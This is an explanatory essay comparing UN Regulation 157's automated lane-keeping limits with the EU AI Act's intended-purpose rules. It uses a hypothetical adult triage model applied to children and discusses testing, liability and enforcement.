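The system must also monitor the driver. It must give a warning unless at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If nothing changes within 15 seconds, it must ask the driver to take over. The car should therefore stop, even on a clear road, if its driver falls asleep, as the driver in Fairfield says he did.

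The ten-second wait means that the car has to look far ahead. If it travels at speed v, waits ten seconds without slowing, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it covers a distance of

d = 10v + v²/8

Waiting for the driver to respond and then stopping takes about 200 metres at 60 km/h and about 520 metres at 130 km/h. For a known event, such as a motorway exit, the regulation requires the system to request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. For an unexpected event, such as bad weather, the system makes the request only when it detects the problem. A car that runs into fog at 130 km/h would then drive another 360 metres before it began to stop, unless it slowed during the wait. It would still have to brake for obstacles during that time, even though its sensors might be working badly.

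According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, the rules originally covered highway driving at up to 60 km/h when they took effect on 22 January 2021. An early United Nations version covered only passenger cars. GlobalAutoRegs reports that governments adopted a proposal in June 2022 to allow lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h. This took effect in January 2023, in a text that also covers buses and lorries. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes to reach a safer stopping place, so a wider operating range requires a better fallback.

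### An adult triage model used on children

Suppose a hospital buys a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency, using measurements such as pulse and breathing rate. The developer trained and tested it only on adults. One winter the children's clinic is full, so the hospital sends children to the main emergency department, where staff enter the children's measurements into the model.

Healthy toddlers have a faster pulse than adults, so the model ranks many of them as more urgent than they are. A pulse of 75 is normal in an adult but can be a danger sign in a newborn, so the model may rank a very sick baby too low. It is mostly right about teenagers, so a nurse who tried it on a few older children would see nothing wrong.

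Annex III includes emergency triage, so the model is high-risk. If the postponed duties already applied, responsibility would depend on the developer's documents:

| What the documents state | Are children within the intended purpose? | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults only, in every document | No | Not in breach if it assessed and reduced the foreseeable risk to children | In breach, because it ignored the instructions and entered unsuitable data |
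| Adults only in the instructions, but a brochure shows a children's ward | Disputed | Probably in breach, because it promoted a use it had not tested | Probably in breach, because the instructions were clear |
| No age limit anywhere | Probably yes | In breach if it cannot show that the model works on children | Probably not in breach for using it on children |

Article 25 probably would not make the hospital a provider, a status that would require it to assess the model for children first. The rule on changed purposes covers only systems that were not already high-risk. The rule on modifications applies only when the system itself is changed, and the hospital is using the same software on different patients. Read literally, the article gives a provider's duties to a company that sorts job applications with a chatbot but not to a hospital that uses an adult triage model on babies. The Commission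 is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could interpret it more broadly.

The hospital in the first row is in breach as soon as it uses the system on a child, but possibly nobody would notice. The nurses see an ordinary score, the developer may see no usage data, and the regulator has had no report. Even the deployer's duty to suspend a risky system refers to risks from using it *in accordance with* the instructions, so no separate duty clearly prompts the hospital to stop a use it should never have started.

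Patient outcomes might not reveal the problem either. Suppose the department sees 1,000 children a year, and staff seriously underestimate how ill an average of three of them are when working alone, and six when using the model. If such cases occur independently, the department would have six or more in about one year in twelve even without the model, so one bad year would be weak evidence against it. Somebody could discover from the logs that the model had scored children, but only by checking them.

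A rule modelled on Regulation 157 would require the software to check each patient's date of birth. For a child, it would give no score and prompt the nurse to use a children's chart, so the nurse would learn of the limit the first time they used the software for a child. If nobody recorded an assessment within, say, five minutes, it would alert a senior doctor and move the child up the queue in the meantime. The developer would be in breach if the software scored a child, and the hospital if staff entered a false date of birth to get a score.

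The AI Act may already require this check because it would be so easy to add. Article 9 puts design ahead of instructions wherever a design change is feasible, and most patient records already contain the patient's age. A regulator could reasonably argue that a developer who foresaw use on children should have blocked it instead of only warning against it.

### Instructions that nobody reads

The AI Act relies heavily on people reading documents, and they often don't. A written policy on face matches did not prevent Robert Dillon's arrest, for example. To address this, the Act makes the organisation responsible for choosing and training the people in charge. Even unread instructions help a regulator or court decide afterwards who was at fault.

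The 2026 amendments weakened the Act's general training duty, which covers all AI systems and already applies. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. That burden is real, but the change also makes it easier to comply by running a short course that has little effect on how staff use a system.

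### Systems without a narrow purpose

Unlike a triage model, which has one use, a chatbot has many. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that intended purpose can be harder to identify for general-purpose systems and for agents that carry out tasks themselves.

The European Commission's draft guidelines would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. Banning a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted it. This would help stop providers from escaping the rules by being vague, but the draft is not binding.

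Clear exclusions create a different problem for customers who ignore them. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to screen job applications with its assistant, Copilot, but somebody at a company does so anyway. The company may become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it, which a lawyer quoted in the article calls a potential "massive time bomb". The ban could also release Microsoft from the duty to help the company, which would then need to document a system it knows very little about.

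A chatbot's accuracy varies within a single use such as legal research, so even a perfect list of permitted uses would not be enough for a lawyer to know when to trust it. Hard limits are also difficult to apply, because a chatbot has no simple fact to check, such as a date of birth. It would have to infer from the conversation what the user is doing and whether it can help reliably.

### What hard limits cost

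Automated lane keeping was originally limited to 60 km/h, which made it useful mainly in motorway traffic jams. A strict age limit can also deny patients useful help. Suppose the triage model misjudges 8% of 16-year-olds, while a small hospital's night staff misjudge 15% of them without it. Excluding 16-year-olds would then do more harm than good. Doctors face a similar choice with medicines, and they prescribe many to children that regulators have approved only for adults.

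The developer could test the model on teenagers and lower the age limit if the results were good. Regulation 157 developed in a similar way, starting with slow traffic and later allowing higher speeds with an extra safeguard. This takes time, and a developer may not bother to test the model on a small group of patients who bring in little money.

Limits can also strand people, since a lane-keeping car that cannot reach the roadside may stop in its own lane. But stopping with hazard lights on is often safer than continuing in unsuitable conditions, for example when the driver has had a heart attack and cannot respond. Most stops should be brief because, unlike a Waymo taxi, the car usually has someone in it who can drive.

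### Checking that the boundary is right

Age is easy to check, but "inclement weather", one of the regulation's examples of an unexpected event, has no obvious cut-off. Regulation 157 requires the system to recognise *all* situations in which it has to hand over. No test can prove this. If a system misses a share q of such situations, its chance of passing n independent tests without a miss is

(1 − q)^n

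A testing body would need about 3,000 tests without a miss to be 95% confident that the system misses fewer than one in 1,000. It would need that many again for each kind of situation the system might handle differently, such as fog, snow or roadworks.

The regulation therefore combines track and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety approach. It also requires a more practical check during use. For example, the sensors might have to detect at least one object at or beyond the manufacturer's declared distance after each start. If fog kept a camera from detecting objects that far away, its measurements would show the problem. The check is only as reliable as the declared distance, and passing it at the start of a trip does not show that the sensors will work in fog ten minutes later.

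The AI Act has a similar difficulty with accuracy, because a provider can test a sepsis alarm honestly at four hospitals and still be unable to predict how well it will work at a fifth. Technical standards may eventually specify what counts as adequate testing, but most were still being prepared in May 2026, according to Data Protection Report.

### Enforcement so far

The high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, so no authority can have punished anyone for breaching them yet. Once they apply, the Council of the European Union's text allows most companies to be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country will decide whether and how much to fine its public bodies, so a public hospital might not be fined at all.

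Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including telling companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limits. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Later that month it asked more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, and it was reviewing the replies in October, according to عرب 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These requests are the closest thing to an enforcement record, but they do not mean that any company broke the law.

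Regulation 157 works mainly through approval before sale. The United Nations lists 57 parties to it, which measures adoption rather than whether the limits work. Countries must notify one another when they approve or refuse a vehicle type, or withdraw an approval. The cars must carry a recorder that can show whether the system or the driver was in control. To judge the regulation, researchers would need to know how often cars reached a limit without detecting it, and how often drivers failed to respond within ten seconds.
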